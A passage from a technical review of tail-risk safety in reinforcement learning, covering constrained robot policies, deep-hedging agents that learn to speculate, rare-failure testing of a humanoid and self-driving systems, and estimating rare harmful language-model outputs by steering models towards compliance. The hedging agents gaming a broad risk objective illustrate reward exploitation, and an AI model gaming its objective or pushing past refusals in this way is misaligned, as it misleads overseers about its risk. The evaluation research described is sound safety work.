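The best-replicated evidence on that price comes from Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*. They require that at most 2 percent of episodes cost more than a limit $\ell$. To enforce this they use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any cost distribution with mean $\mu$ below $\ell$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$P(C > \ell) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (\ell-\mu)^2}.$$

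The mean has to be seven standard deviations below the limit for the right-hand side to be 2 percent, so the method, called Canary, is very cautious.

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on a rebuilt version of PointGoal1, in 30 training runs with a limit of 100. An unconstrained robot exceeded the limit in 51 percent of episodes and had a return of 69.0. With Canary, the robot exceeded it in 1.1 percent of episodes and had a return of 4.0. With a competing method that constrains CVaR, the figures were 1.5 percent and 6.4. Both methods kept the rate below 2 percent in 87 percent of runs, but they lost more than 90 percent of the unconstrained robot's return.

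Canary is cautious, but its signal is steadier than a direct estimate of the worst episodes. With 100 episodes, an estimate of the worst 10% rests on ten of them and an estimate of the worst 2% on two, and a rarer failure may not appear at all. Tangri and Calliess show that the relative variance of a CVaR estimate is inversely proportional to the share of episodes it covers. A mean and a standard deviation use every episode with some cost, so their estimates remain usable when the permitted share is small.

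Another way to estimate tail costs from few bad episodes is to assume that costs follow a normal distribution. In the PointGoal test, the limit was typically five standard deviations above Canary's mean cost, so a normal distribution would predict a violation less than once in a million episodes. The actual rate was about 30,000 times the predicted rate. This mismatch may partly explain why WCSAC, which Tetteh and Fleming implemented with a normal distribution, had a worst-10% cost of 180 on Hopper. They also gave it the same fixed multiplier on every task, which may also have contributed.

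Some methods model extreme outcomes more closely. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses extreme value theory to model the tail and trains more often on extreme samples. In Chemingui and colleagues' comparison, it matched SteinGate's safety on PointGoal1, but its return in safe episodes was only 3.7. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) discards the lowest predicted costs and the highest predicted rewards, which makes both estimates more pessimistic.

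Keswani and colleagues combine a tail-driven multiplier with a quantile cost network, two of the remedies that failed for Tetteh and Fleming. On PointGoal1 they report a return of 11.0 and a mean cost of 16.9. They built the method to control the tail, but their main comparison gives only the mean, which would allow a worst-10% cost as high as 169. The same comparison includes WCSAC, this time with a quantile network, which had a return of 5.5 and a mean cost of 3.2. Its worst-10% cost in those tests was therefore at most 32. WCSAC thus did some useful work with a nearly safe tail, which none of Tetteh and Fleming's four remedies achieved.

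Hou and colleagues add a penalty where five separately trained cost networks disagree. Disagreement indicates an unfamiliar situation, so the penalty misses bad luck in familiar ones. It also works only while the ordinary multiplier is above zero, which was true for only 0.1 percent of updates on Ant. When the mean constraint is slack, nothing in the method acts on the tail, even though a policy can be within budget on average and far over it in its worst episodes.

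*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) leaves the trained policy unchanged and blocks its dangerous actions as it runs. At each step, the permitted cost is at most the remaining budget divided by the remaining steps. With a budget of 25 and 1,000 steps, the initial allowance would be 0.025, so a violation costing one unit would be forbidden until about the last 25 steps. On four simulated driving tasks, this method cut the average collision rate from 8.2 percent to 0.7 percent. Because the rule applies within each episode, it can limit the worst episodes as well as the average. But the guarantee requires accurate cost predictions and a safe alternative in every state, which a robot already deep inside a hazard may not have.

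## A hedging agent that learned to speculate

Tetteh and Fleming used the average of the worst episodes because a mean hid severe losses. In finance, that average, called conditional value at risk (CVaR), is often the only objective, and the share of outcomes it covers can determine whether an agent reduces risk or gambles. Option hedging is a good test case because a textbook method gives a benchmark for every position the agent takes.

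### Options and hedges

A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike, on a set date. If the strike is 100 and the share is worth 112 on that date, the option pays 12. If the share is worth less than 100, the option pays nothing. The seller receives a fixed sum at the start and owes the payoff at the end, so a sharp rise in the share price can cost the seller many times what the buyer paid.

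The seller can offset this risk by holding some of the shares. In delta hedging, the number of shares held equals the option's delta, which is how much the option's price changes per unit change in the share price, for small changes. With a delta of 0.5, a rise of 1 in the share price adds about 0.50 to what the seller owes, and half a share gains 0.50. The delta moves towards 1 as the share price climbs above the strike and towards 0 as it falls below, so the seller keeps adjusting the holding. In the idealised Black-Scholes market, which has constant volatility and continuous, costless trading, this hedge reproduces the option's payoff exactly, so the seller doesn't need to predict whether the share price will rise.

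Real hedgers trade at intervals while volatility changes, so some error remains. Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis (2026), in *Distributional Deep Hedging*, describe an alternative called deep hedging. A neural network reads the state of the market and chooses the position, and training adjusts the network to improve a chosen measure of risk over many simulated price paths. For the seller of a call with strike $K$, the final hedging error is

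$$\xi = \max(S_T - K,\, 0) - V_T,$$

where $S_T$ is the final share price and $V_T$ the final value of the hedging portfolio. A positive error is a loss. Nothing in this objective tells the network to imitate a delta hedge, or to hedge at all if something else lowers the measured risk.

### One option, eight objectives

François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?*, trained agents to hedge a call option lasting 63 trading days. The share price and the strike were both 100, and the seller received 3.16. In the simulated market, volatility varied over time and rose more after price falls than after rises. The market's parameters came from daily S&P 500 data for 2016 to 2020. The share price rose by an average of 0.06 percent a day, or about 15 percent a year, while the interest rate was 2.66 percent a year. Each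 agent trained on 400,000 simulated price paths, and the tests used another 100,000.

The agents differed only in what share of their worst outcomes the objective averaged. The paper labels each objective by its confidence level, which is 100% minus that share. The objective at the 95% level is the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, and at the 1% level it is the average of the worst 99%.

To detect speculation, François and colleagues subtracted the delta hedge from the learned position. Both hedges cover the same option, so its payoff cancels out, leaving a series of share trades that starts with no money. They call this the difference strategy. If the agent has only improved the hedge, these trades should resemble insurance and earn little or nothing on average. Large average profits with occasional severe losses suggest that the agent is speculating.

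The table shows scores for the learned and delta hedges on the share that the agent trained on. Negative scores are profits. The delta hedge scores are calculated from the differences that the paper reports.

| Outcomes averaged | Learned hedge | Delta hedge | Difference strategy: mean profit | Difference strategy: risk | Correlation of positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 99% | −1.918 | −0.550 | 1.372 | −1.306 | −0.270 |
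| Worst 95% | −1.852 | −0.501 | 1.372 | −1.167 | −0.271 |
| Worst 90% | −1.767 | −0.442 | 1.371 | −1.038 | −0.272 |
| Worst 80% | −1.575 | −0.319 | 1.371 | −0.807 | −0.273 |
| Worst 50% | −0.614 | 0.177 | 1.370 | 0.071 | −0.273 |
| Worst 15% | 1.505 | 1.634 | −0.039 | 1.208 | 0.939 |
| Worst 10% | 2.055 | 2.183 | −0.225 | 1.599 | 0.963 |
| Worst 5% | 3.102 | 3.223 | −0.369 | 2.121 | 0.969 |

The five agents with the broadest objectives abandoned the hedge. Their extra trades earned about 1.37 on average, over 40 percent of the option's price, but had a fat tail of losses. The other three agents followed the delta hedge closely and gave up some average profit to reduce their worst losses.

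The training score alone would have been misleading. All eight agents beat the delta hedge on their own objectives, and the agent that averaged the worst 99% of outcomes appeared to improve on it the most, by 1.368. The agent that averaged the worst 5% was still hedging, but its improvement was only 0.121.

### The blind spot

An average over most outcomes lets ordinary gains cancel rare losses. Suppose a share rises by 10 with probability 60 percent and falls by 10 with probability 40 percent, and borrowing is free. Over the worst 90% of outcomes, buying one share has an average result of

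$$\frac{0.4 \times (-10) + 0.5 \times 10}{0.9} \approx 1.1,$$

which is a profit. Over the worst 50%, the average is a loss of 6. A hedger scored on the worst 90% can therefore improve the score by buying shares, even without an option to hedge. François and colleagues call a trading strategy a statistical arbitrage if it costs nothing to start and the risk measure rates it as strictly less risky than doing nothing. The difference strategy met this definition for the four broadest objectives and narrowly missed it for the worst 50%.

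The bet also has no best size under this measure because, as Cherrat and colleagues explain, doubling a position doubles its average result over any given worst fraction of outcomes. If one borrowed share improves the score by 1.1, ten improve it by 11.

*Mean-ρ portfolio selection and ρ-arbitrage for coherent risk measures* (Herdegen and Khan, 2020) gives an exact condition for ruling out this kind of arbitrage in a market with a single trading period. When risk is measured by the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes, there must be a way to reweight the outcomes that leaves no trade with an expected profit and multiplies each outcome's probability by less than $1/\alpha$. In the example, making a rise and a fall equally likely removes the expected profit. This multiplies the probability of a fall by $0.5/0.4 = 1.25$, so the arbitrage disappears when $\alpha$ is below 80%.

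The condition helps explain the pattern in the table, although the 63-day market is more complicated. With the worst 99%, no probability may rise by more than about 1 percent, which leaves almost no room to cancel an upward trend. With the worst 5%, a probability can rise by a factor of almost 20. But even a narrow share is not safe in every market. Herdegen and Khan prove that only a measure as conservative as the single worst case can rule out the problem in general. Armstrong and Brigo (2019), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, also found realistic markets in which limits on this kind of average fail to restrain traders who seek tail risk. The result depended heavily on the risk manager's choice of probability model.

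### Did the borrowing cap set the size of the bet?

The average profit barely changes between the worst-99% and worst-50% agents, which suggests that something other than the risk measure fixed their positions. The likely cause is a cap on borrowing. François and colleagues limited each agent's debt to 100, so the most shares it could hold at any time was

$$\frac{V_t + 100}{S_t}.$$

At the start this is $(3.16 + 100)/100$, or about 1.03 shares. The paper does not report how often the agents reached the cap, so the claim that it binds is an inference, but the other results fit that claim closely.

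An agent that always buys as many shares as the cap allows owes 100 and holds about 1.03 shares throughout, because dividends pay most of the interest. If the share ends above 100, the option takes away nearly all the gain on one share and leaves a profit of about $0.03\,S_T$, or 3.3 at a final price of 110. If the share ends below 100, the result is about $1.03\,S_T - 100$, a loss of 7.3 at a price of 90. The agent effectively keeps the option's price in exchange for bearing most of the loss if the market falls.

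The reported scores are consistent with this. The worst-99% agent averaged a profit of 1.918 over nearly all outcomes, and the worst-50% agent averaged 0.614 over the worse half of its outcomes. If both followed the same policy, the better half must have averaged about $2 \times 1.918 - 0.614 = 3.2$. An agent at the cap would earn close to that whenever the share ended moderately above 100.

The cap would also explain the rank correlation of −0.27, which might otherwise suggest that these agents traded against the delta hedge. Rank correlation ignores the size of movements, so if the agents stayed at about 1.03 shares, the figure reflects only tiny changes in an almost constant position. A straight-line fit to the delta hedge explained 0.3 percent of the variation in their positions.

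The best policy would then be to go right up to the limit, as with the robots' safety budgets. The profit of 1.37 would reflect how much the agents could borrow, and they would probably have bet more under a looser cap.

### A hedge plus a bet

François and colleagues were testing a claim by Horikawa and Nakagawa (2024), in *ディープヘッジとデルタヘッジの関連性と統計的裁定戦略の活用* ("Relationship between deep hedging and delta hedging"). Their theorem applies to an option that share trading can reproduce exactly, with no trading costs and no interest. It states that

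$$\text{deep hedge} = \text{delta hedge} + \text{statistical arbitrage strategy}.$$

Any position the agent takes equals the delta hedge plus some extra trades. The delta hedge cancels the option's payoff and leaves a fixed amount of cash, which shifts the risk score by a constant. The agent can therefore improve its score only through the extra trades, so it chooses the ones that score best on the risk measure.

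The theorem doesn't imply that every deep hedger speculates, because Horikawa and Nakagawa define statistical arbitrage more weakly than François and colleagues do. Under the weaker definition, a statistical arbitrage can have a risk of exactly zero, so doing nothing counts as one. If the risk measure gives no bet a lower risk than doing nothing, the theorem still holds and the deep hedge is the same as the delta hedge.

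Horikawa and Nakagawa tested the theorem with a share price that started at 1 and had a volatility of 20 percent. One agent minimised entropic risk, which penalises losses exponentially. The gap between the deep hedge and the delta hedge grew as they raised the share's annual drift, or average rate of increase, from zero to 20 percent. Subtracting the best bet, which they calculated separately, removed the gap.

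The size of that bet depends on the units. For small profits and losses $X$, their entropic measure is close to half the variance minus the mean. Over a short period $t$, holding $n$ extra shares with drift $\mu$ and volatility $\sigma$ has a mean profit of $n\mu t$ and a variance of $n^2\sigma^2 t$, so the best choice is

$$n = \frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

A drift of 5 percent gives $0.05/0.04 = 1.25$ extra shares, more than a delta hedge would ever hold for one call. If the share price were 100 and the risk formula stayed the same, the drift would give only 0.0125 extra shares. Low effective risk aversion therefore explains much of the speculation in this experiment.

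When the objective was the average of the worst 50% of outcomes, Horikawa and Nakagawa found almost no gap at any drift, and suggested that a hedger with this objective could ignore estimates of drift. François and colleagues' agent had the same kind of objective but abandoned its hedge. Drift alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since 15% is within the range Horikawa and Nakagawa tested.

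A more likely explanation is that delta hedging is imperfect in François and colleagues' market. If it left no error, the scores of the delta hedge and the extra trades would add up exactly to the agent's score. For the worst-50% agent, they add up to $0.177 + 0.071 = 0.248$, but the agent scored −0.614, which is much better. The extra trades and the delta hedge must have done badly on different paths, so the combination looked safer than their separate scores suggested. This also shows a weakness in the formal arbitrage test, which scored the extra trades alone and did not flag them. The bet was still visible in the extra trades' average profit and their low correlation with the delta hedge.

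### Removing the drift

In *Deep Hedging*, Buehler, Murray and colleagues (2021) had already proposed removing the incentive to speculate from the simulated market. They note that the S&P 500 rose over the preceding decade, so an agent trained on its history may learn to profit by owning shares and selling insurance against falls. A hedge that depends on estimates of average returns is fragile because those estimates are unreliable.

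Their method first trains a network to trade with no option position to hedge, so it learns only to seek profit. The method then gives less weight to simulated paths where this trader gains and more to those where it loses. With exponential utility, the weight is proportional to $e^{-\lambda G}$, where $G$ is the trader's gain on the path and $\lambda$ is its risk aversion. At the trader's best strategy, no small extra trade can raise its expected utility. Without trading costs, this is equivalent to no trade having an expected profit under the new weights.

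In the earlier example, the method makes the rise and the fall equally likely. Buying the share then earns nothing on average, so an agent trained on the reweighted outcomes has no reason to buy it except to hedge.

Buehler and colleagues tested this on 100,000 simulated paths based on the EURO STOXX 50 index. After reweighting, expected gains on the options stayed within trading costs, and a newly trained trader made profits clustered tightly around zero. In a market simulated by a neural network, they trained one hedge on the original paths and a second on the reweighted paths. The second had a narrower range of results, but the ranges matched once they subtracted the profit-seeking trades from the first. When they shifted the probabilities of the paths to make the assumed upward trend less reliable, the first hedge became much worse and the second barely changed.

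François and colleagues suspect that this method may not be enough, because their worst-50% agent speculated without meeting the formal definition of statistical arbitrage. But Buehler and colleagues define the term more broadly, as any strategy with a positive expected gain. The difference strategy qualifies because its average profit is 1.37, so reweighting should remove it. A more serious limitation is that the method corrects only average returns and cannot add crashes that the simulator never produces.

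### A test that found no speculation

In a later study, *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface*, François, Gauthier and colleagues (2025) report agents that hedge without speculating. The agents hedged a straddle, which combines a call with an option to sell at the same strike, and could trade both the share and a longer-dated call. Without trading costs, the average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes was 0.51 for the learned hedge, 3.61 for delta hedging and 1.93 for delta-gamma hedging, which also uses the longer-dated call to offset changes in delta.

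The researchers added a penalty meant to prevent speculation, in particular doubling strategies, in which an agent raises its stakes after each loss to win the money back. The penalty is the probability that, at any time during the hedge, the portfolio falls short of the straddle's value by more than the portfolio was worth at the start. It therefore includes shortfalls that an objective based only on the final result would leave out.

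They then subtracted the delta-gamma hedge from the learned hedge and found that the difference had positive risk in every case, so it was not statistical arbitrage. This does not contradict the 2024 result, because the test covered only the worst 5% of outcomes and an average of squared losses that counts gains as zero. The 2024 worst-5% agent did not speculate either, and the new study has no agents with broader objectives such as the worst 50%. The squared-loss result is also uninformative, because arbitrage requires negative risk and an average of squares can never be negative.

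The average profits are more convincing. The worst-5% agent made 0.087 per straddle, barely more than the 0.069 from delta-gamma hedging. Its holdings of the longer-dated call were also almost uncorrelated with the expected profit on that call.

A consistent difference from the delta hedge is harder to interpret outside simulation. Zernikov (2026), in *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, trained agents on real S&P 500 options, with penalties for daily losses and no reward for gains. Here the hedger owned the call and bet against the index to offset it. The agents usually made this bet smaller than the delta hedge would. Zernikov argues that the delta hedge is too large because volatility tends to rise when the index falls, which supports the call's price. But a smaller bet also leaves the hedger better off when the market rises, as deliberate speculation would. The agents lost reward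 on bad days in 2022, which fits either explanation.

### Two policies that differ on one path in a thousand

Averaging only the worst small fraction of outcomes discourages speculation but leaves the agent few cases to learn from, as with the robots. A training batch of 1,000 paths, the size used in the 2024 study, contains only one path from the worst 0.1%.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, tried to get more information from the less extreme losses. Their method chooses a loss threshold $u$ and fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model of extremes, to the amounts by which losses exceed it. If a share $p$ of paths exceeds the threshold, the estimated average of the worst share $\alpha$ is

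$$u + \frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left[1 + \frac{(p/\alpha)^{\xi} - 1}{\xi}\right],$$

where $\sigma$ now measures the spread of the excess losses and $\xi$ how slowly their tail thins out. For example, suppose 5 percent of paths lose more than 10, with $\sigma = 5$ and $\xi = 0.2$. The estimated average of the worst 0.1% is then about 53, based on 50 paths in every thousand instead of one. If no threshold passes a statistical test of fit, training uses the ordinary average.

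The researchers compared the two methods on a call option with a strike of 140 when the share price was 100. Rare upward jumps could make the option very expensive for its seller. Both agents aimed to minimise the average of the worst 0.1% of hedging errors. The researchers tested them on 100,000 ordinary paths and on 3,000 paths drawn only from the 0.1% with the largest option payoffs.

| Hedging error | Ordinary training, all paths | Extreme-value training, all paths | Ordinary training, extreme paths | Extreme-value training, extreme paths |
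|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Largest | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The two agents perform almost identically on ordinary paths, but on the extreme paths the agent with extreme-value training has a 43 percent lower mean loss. The general test could hardly have revealed this, since a difference of 7.46 on one path in a thousand changes the overall mean by less than 0.01. The advantage persisted when the researchers cut the training data from 400,000 paths to 50,000.

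Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn against reading this as an equal reduction in overall risk. During training, both methods tried to minimise the average of the worst 0.1% of hedging errors, and they eventually reached similar values. The extreme test instead selects paths by the option's payoff, so it may miss large losses that arise in other ways.

Every path in the extreme test ends with a very high share price. If the price rises from 100 to 220, holding 0.06 more shares before the rise cuts the loss by about 7, but those extra shares lose money when the price falls. An agent that always held 1.03 shares, as the speculating agents of the 2024 study probably did, would do extremely well on these paths, because its severe losses come when the market falls.

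## A humanoid controller that falls once in 110,000 episodes

The extreme test of the hedging agents worked because the researchers knew to choose the paths with the largest option payoffs. With a robot, nobody may know which situations lead to disaster, and ordinary testing may never produce one. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied this problem at DeepMind in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, using a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand.

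Each episode starts from a different standing pose and lasts up to 1,000 steps. The reward rises with the height of the head, and if the head drops below 0.7 metres, the episode ends with a large penalty. The reward therefore penalises falls directly, but they became so rare that training had few left to learn from. The median of five trained controllers fell once in 110,000 episodes, after just under 300,000 episodes of training.

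### What a clean record proves

Suppose a policy fails with probability $p$ in each episode, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ episodes without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance has dropped to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A policy with a higher failure rate would produce a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. *R-BED* (2026) uses the exact formula to calculate that, with 95 percent confidence, 29 clean trials put the rate below 10 percent, 299 below 1 percent and 2,995 below 0.1 percent. The approximation is known as the rule of three. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), Eypasch and colleagues argued in 1995 that doctors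 should report such bounds for complications that have not yet occurred, because having seen no cases does not mean there is no risk.

A clean run of 100 episodes, the usual length of Tetteh and Fleming's tests, shows only that the failure rate is below about 3 percent. For the humanoid, a test of 10,000 episodes would come out clean 91 percent of the time, and the bound would then be 33 times the true rate. A 95% chance of seeing even one fall takes about 330,000 episodes, which is more than the controller needed for training. (An appendix to the 2018 paper overstates the problem. It puts the chance of seeing no failure in $2/p$ episodes at over 50 percent, but its own formula gives 13.5 percent.)

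Real-world tests can be far more expensive. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To show that its cars crash less than once every 100 million miles, the company would need to drive them about 300 million miles without a crash.

The bound also assumes that the designers chose the policy before the test. Suppose they test 50 policies that all fail at a rate of exactly $3/n$. Each has a 5 percent chance of a clean record, so there is a 92 percent chance that at least one policy will have a clean record. If the designers pick that policy for its clean record and quote the bound, they have applied optimisation pressure to the test.

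### Learning where weaker versions fall

Uesato and colleagues wanted to test the humanoid mainly in the poses most likely to make it fall. A neural network could learn to recognise such poses from examples of falls, but the finished controller almost never falls. They therefore trained the network on falls by earlier versions of the same controller, which had already been recorded during training.

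The training records list each episode's starting pose, the stage of training, the amount of random noise in the actions and whether the humanoid fell. The researchers discarded the earliest episodes, when it fell very often, and kept the last 200,000. They then trained a network to predict the probability of a fall from the pose, stage and noise level. For a new pose, the network finds the 32 most similar poses in the records and averages their outcomes, giving more weight to closer matches.

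To search for a failure, the method draws 10,000 random poses, picks the one with the highest predicted risk and runs the real controller from it. If the humanoid stays up, the method draws another 10,000. This saves time because a prediction takes almost no computation compared with a simulated episode. The median controller fell after an average of 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 under random testing. Finding a fall took six minutes of computing time instead of 77 hours, although training the predictor took another 70 minutes.

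A simpler method is to rerun the poses that caused falls during training. This usually beat random testing, but it failed for one of the five controllers, which had learned to handle all of those poses and still fell from others. The predictor, by contrast, could generalise from earlier falls to similar poses.

### From finding falls to estimating their rate

A search that finds a fall in 33 episodes does not show how often the humanoid falls in normal use, because the search deliberately chose bad poses. Importance sampling corrects for this. Let $P(x)$ be the normal probability of starting in pose $x$ and $Q(x)$ its probability in the test. Each fall counts in proportion to the ratio of the two:

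$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the humanoid fell in episode $i$ and 0 otherwise. If $f(x)$ is the true probability of a fall from pose $x$, the expected value of each term is

$$\sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,f(x) = \sum_x P(x)\,f(x),$$

which is the normal failure rate. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any choice of $Q$, provided that the test can reach every pose from which a fall is possible.

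For example, suppose 1 percent of starting poses are awkward, and the humanoid falls in one in 1,000 episodes that start from them and never falls in the rest. The true failure rate is one in 100,000, so a random test of 10,000 episodes would probably show no falls. If half the episodes start from awkward poses instead, the test should show about five falls. Each counts as $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$ of a fall, so the estimate is $5 \times 0.02/10{,}000$, or one in 100,000.

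Uesato and colleagues prove that the most precise estimate comes from testing each pose in proportion to $P(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. If two poses are equally common but one is four times as likely to cause a fall, that pose gets twice as many tests. The designer doesn't know $f$, so the method uses the network's predictions instead. It draws a random pose and accepts it for testing with a probability equal to the square root of the predicted risk. It then weights each fall by the average of this square root over many random poses, divided by the square root for the pose that led to the fall.

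This is why data from weaker agents can work. If the network overestimates every risk tenfold because it learned from clumsier versions, the error cancels out. The network only has to estimate accurately how risky each pose is relative to the others.

The researchers measured how many episodes each method needed for its estimate to fall within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95 percent of the time. They also tested a simulated racing car, which starts each episode on a new track and fails if it hits a wall.

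| Episodes needed | Humanoid, random | Humanoid, predictor | Car, random | Car, predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To find one failure | 110,000 | 33 | 1,000 | 5 |
| To estimate the failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 11,000 | 750 |

The gain is much smaller for estimation (34-fold) than for search (more than 3,000-fold for the humanoid), because an estimate has to cover every kind of fall, while a search can stop at the first one.

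### Fifty policies that looked alike

Designers often have to choose between several trained policies. Uesato and colleagues saved 50 versions of the humanoid controller from different points in training and tried to find the most reliable. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, or about 10,000 per policy if spread evenly, 36 of the 50 had never fallen, so the test gave no basis for choosing among them. But the 36 were not equally safe. When the researchers ran 160,000 episodes on every policy to measure the true failure rates, only two of the 50 had no falls.

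The predictor-based method soon exposed the weaker policies and chose one that was more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have chosen. Keeping the final version would not have been safe either, because the failure rate rose and fell during training. Average return usually improves fairly steadily, but an event that happens once in 100,000 episodes hardly affects it.

### When weaker agents mislead

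The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. If they don't, the predictor picks the wrong situations to test. This would probably have happened in Pan and colleagues' traffic experiment, where only a larger network stopped the car on the ramp. A predictor trained on the smaller networks' mistakes would have had no examples of this behaviour to learn from.

A missed type of failure can also make an unbiased estimate misleading. In the numerical example, suppose another 1 percent of poses cause a fall one time in 1,000, which doubles the true rate to two in 100,000. The predictor rates these poses as safe, so the test uses them in only one episode in 10,000. About 999 out of 1,000 such tests will include no fall of the second kind and give roughly half the true rate. The remaining test will include one, which will be weighted as 100 falls and give a rate of about 1 percent,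 500 times too high. The average over all the tests is right, but a designer who runs one test will almost certainly get an answer that is too low.

Uesato and colleagues suggest that this danger is limited because a predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates the risk. This is only partly reassuring, because an overestimate across all poses cancels out and doesn't protect against missing a pose whose risk the predictor underrates relative to others. Their humanoid predictor also assigns higher risks to unfamiliar poses, which is a better safeguard. They also propose running random tests alongside the method and relying on the random tests' results if they find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it doesn't help when failures are too rare for random tests to find.

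The researchers confirmed their estimates by running 20 million random episodes in simulation, which nobody could do with a physical robot. The method also draws every pose from the usual starting distribution, so it does not test situations outside that distribution, whereas an opponent trained to find weaknesses could.

### Accelerated road tests

Later work applies the same idea to self-driving vehicles. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which the surrounding cars normally drive as people do. At each moment, the program identifies the car most likely to cause a crash and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more probable. If the test raises the probability of a driver cutting in from one in 10,000 to one in 10, a resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash.

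To judge which manoeuvres are dangerous, the program has to predict how the tested car would respond. It uses a model of a human driver as a stand-in for the car, much as Uesato and colleagues used weaker agents. This should work well for situations that are hard for any driver, but less well for faults specific to the car's software.

The same team tested an open-source driving system, Autoware.Universe, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026). From about 3,500 simulated laps of a test track, they estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. The system also had a fault that a human-driver model would not predict. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular position relative to Autoware's car, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. The test exposed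 this fault because it simulates whole trips in varied traffic. The developers later fixed it.

The result is weak evidence that the method can measure very rare failures, because Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, often enough for ordinary testing to reveal the problem. A car as safe as a human driver would crash about once every 330,000 miles, and by the $3/n$ bound, showing that a car is at least that safe would take a million miles without a crash. The software also received the exact positions of other vehicles, so the estimate excludes crashes caused by faulty perception.

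In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), two learned search methods found failures in a more reliable system, a commercial self-driving truck system, where random testing found none. But a search can also produce crashes that no driver could avoid. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) warns that results are highly erroneous when the surrounding traffic is pushed to extremes without regard to what the tested vehicle could possibly handle. Uesato and colleagues had guarded against unavoidable falls by taking their starting poses only from runs in which another trained controller stayed upright.

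### Rare responses from language models

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may occasionally give a harmful response to a request it normally refuses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful responses to 1.6 percent of the requests. With 10,000 sampled responses per request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful response.

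To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, they made a deliberately unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activations towards compliance. This version serves the same purpose as the weaker agent because it produces harmful responses more often. Each harmful response is weighted by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's. These weights can be calculated exactly because both models assign a probability to every response. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough for probabilities of around one in 10,000.

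Even an accurate estimate for one request is a poor guide to similar ones. The researchers estimated that Phi-4 would respond harmfully to a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender about five times in a trillion, but 1.5 times in 1,000 when the question was reworded. The first rate is too low to check by sampling, while the second is high enough to matter in everyday use.

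The unsafe version also has to produce every kind of response that counts as a failure. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a small model wrote toxic stories, using two methods that sample from a distribution tilted towards toxicity. Both estimates were within 8 percent of the true rate under the original definition of failure. When the researchers reused the samples with a broader definition that included milder stories, the estimates were about 60 percent too low, because both methods had concentrated on the most toxic stories and rarely produced the milder ones.

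Their own method samples only from the original model. It pauses a batch of unfinished stories at intervals, copies some of those that seem to be heading towards toxicity, drops some of the others and adjusts the weights to compensate. With the broader definition, the estimates from most versions averaged within about 2 percent of the true rate. Single runs are less reliable. On another prompt, where the true rate was about one in 80,000, the spread of results across 40 runs was larger than the rate.

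These methods can also fail on still rarer events. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied small models and outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs leading to these outputs often found none and estimated the probability as zero, which is as misleading as a random test that finds no failures. Another method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu argue that overestimating can be the better error when missing a failure is worse than raising a false alarm.

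### Forecasting from a small sample

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that, for any fixed number of roughly independent tests, some failures are so rare that passing every test is little evidence against them, however varied the prompts. Forecasting tries to get round this limit by recording more than passes and failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each query would produce a harmful output, even when that probability was tiny. They found that the highest probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows.

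If $Q(n)$ is the probability exceeded by only one query in $n$, their rule is approximately

$$-\log Q(n) = A\,n^{-k},$$

with $A$ and $k$ fitted to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. In powers of ten, the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third. The rule predicts that it will shrink by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The riskiest query in 100,000 should therefore have a chance of about $10^{-1.78}$, or one in 60.

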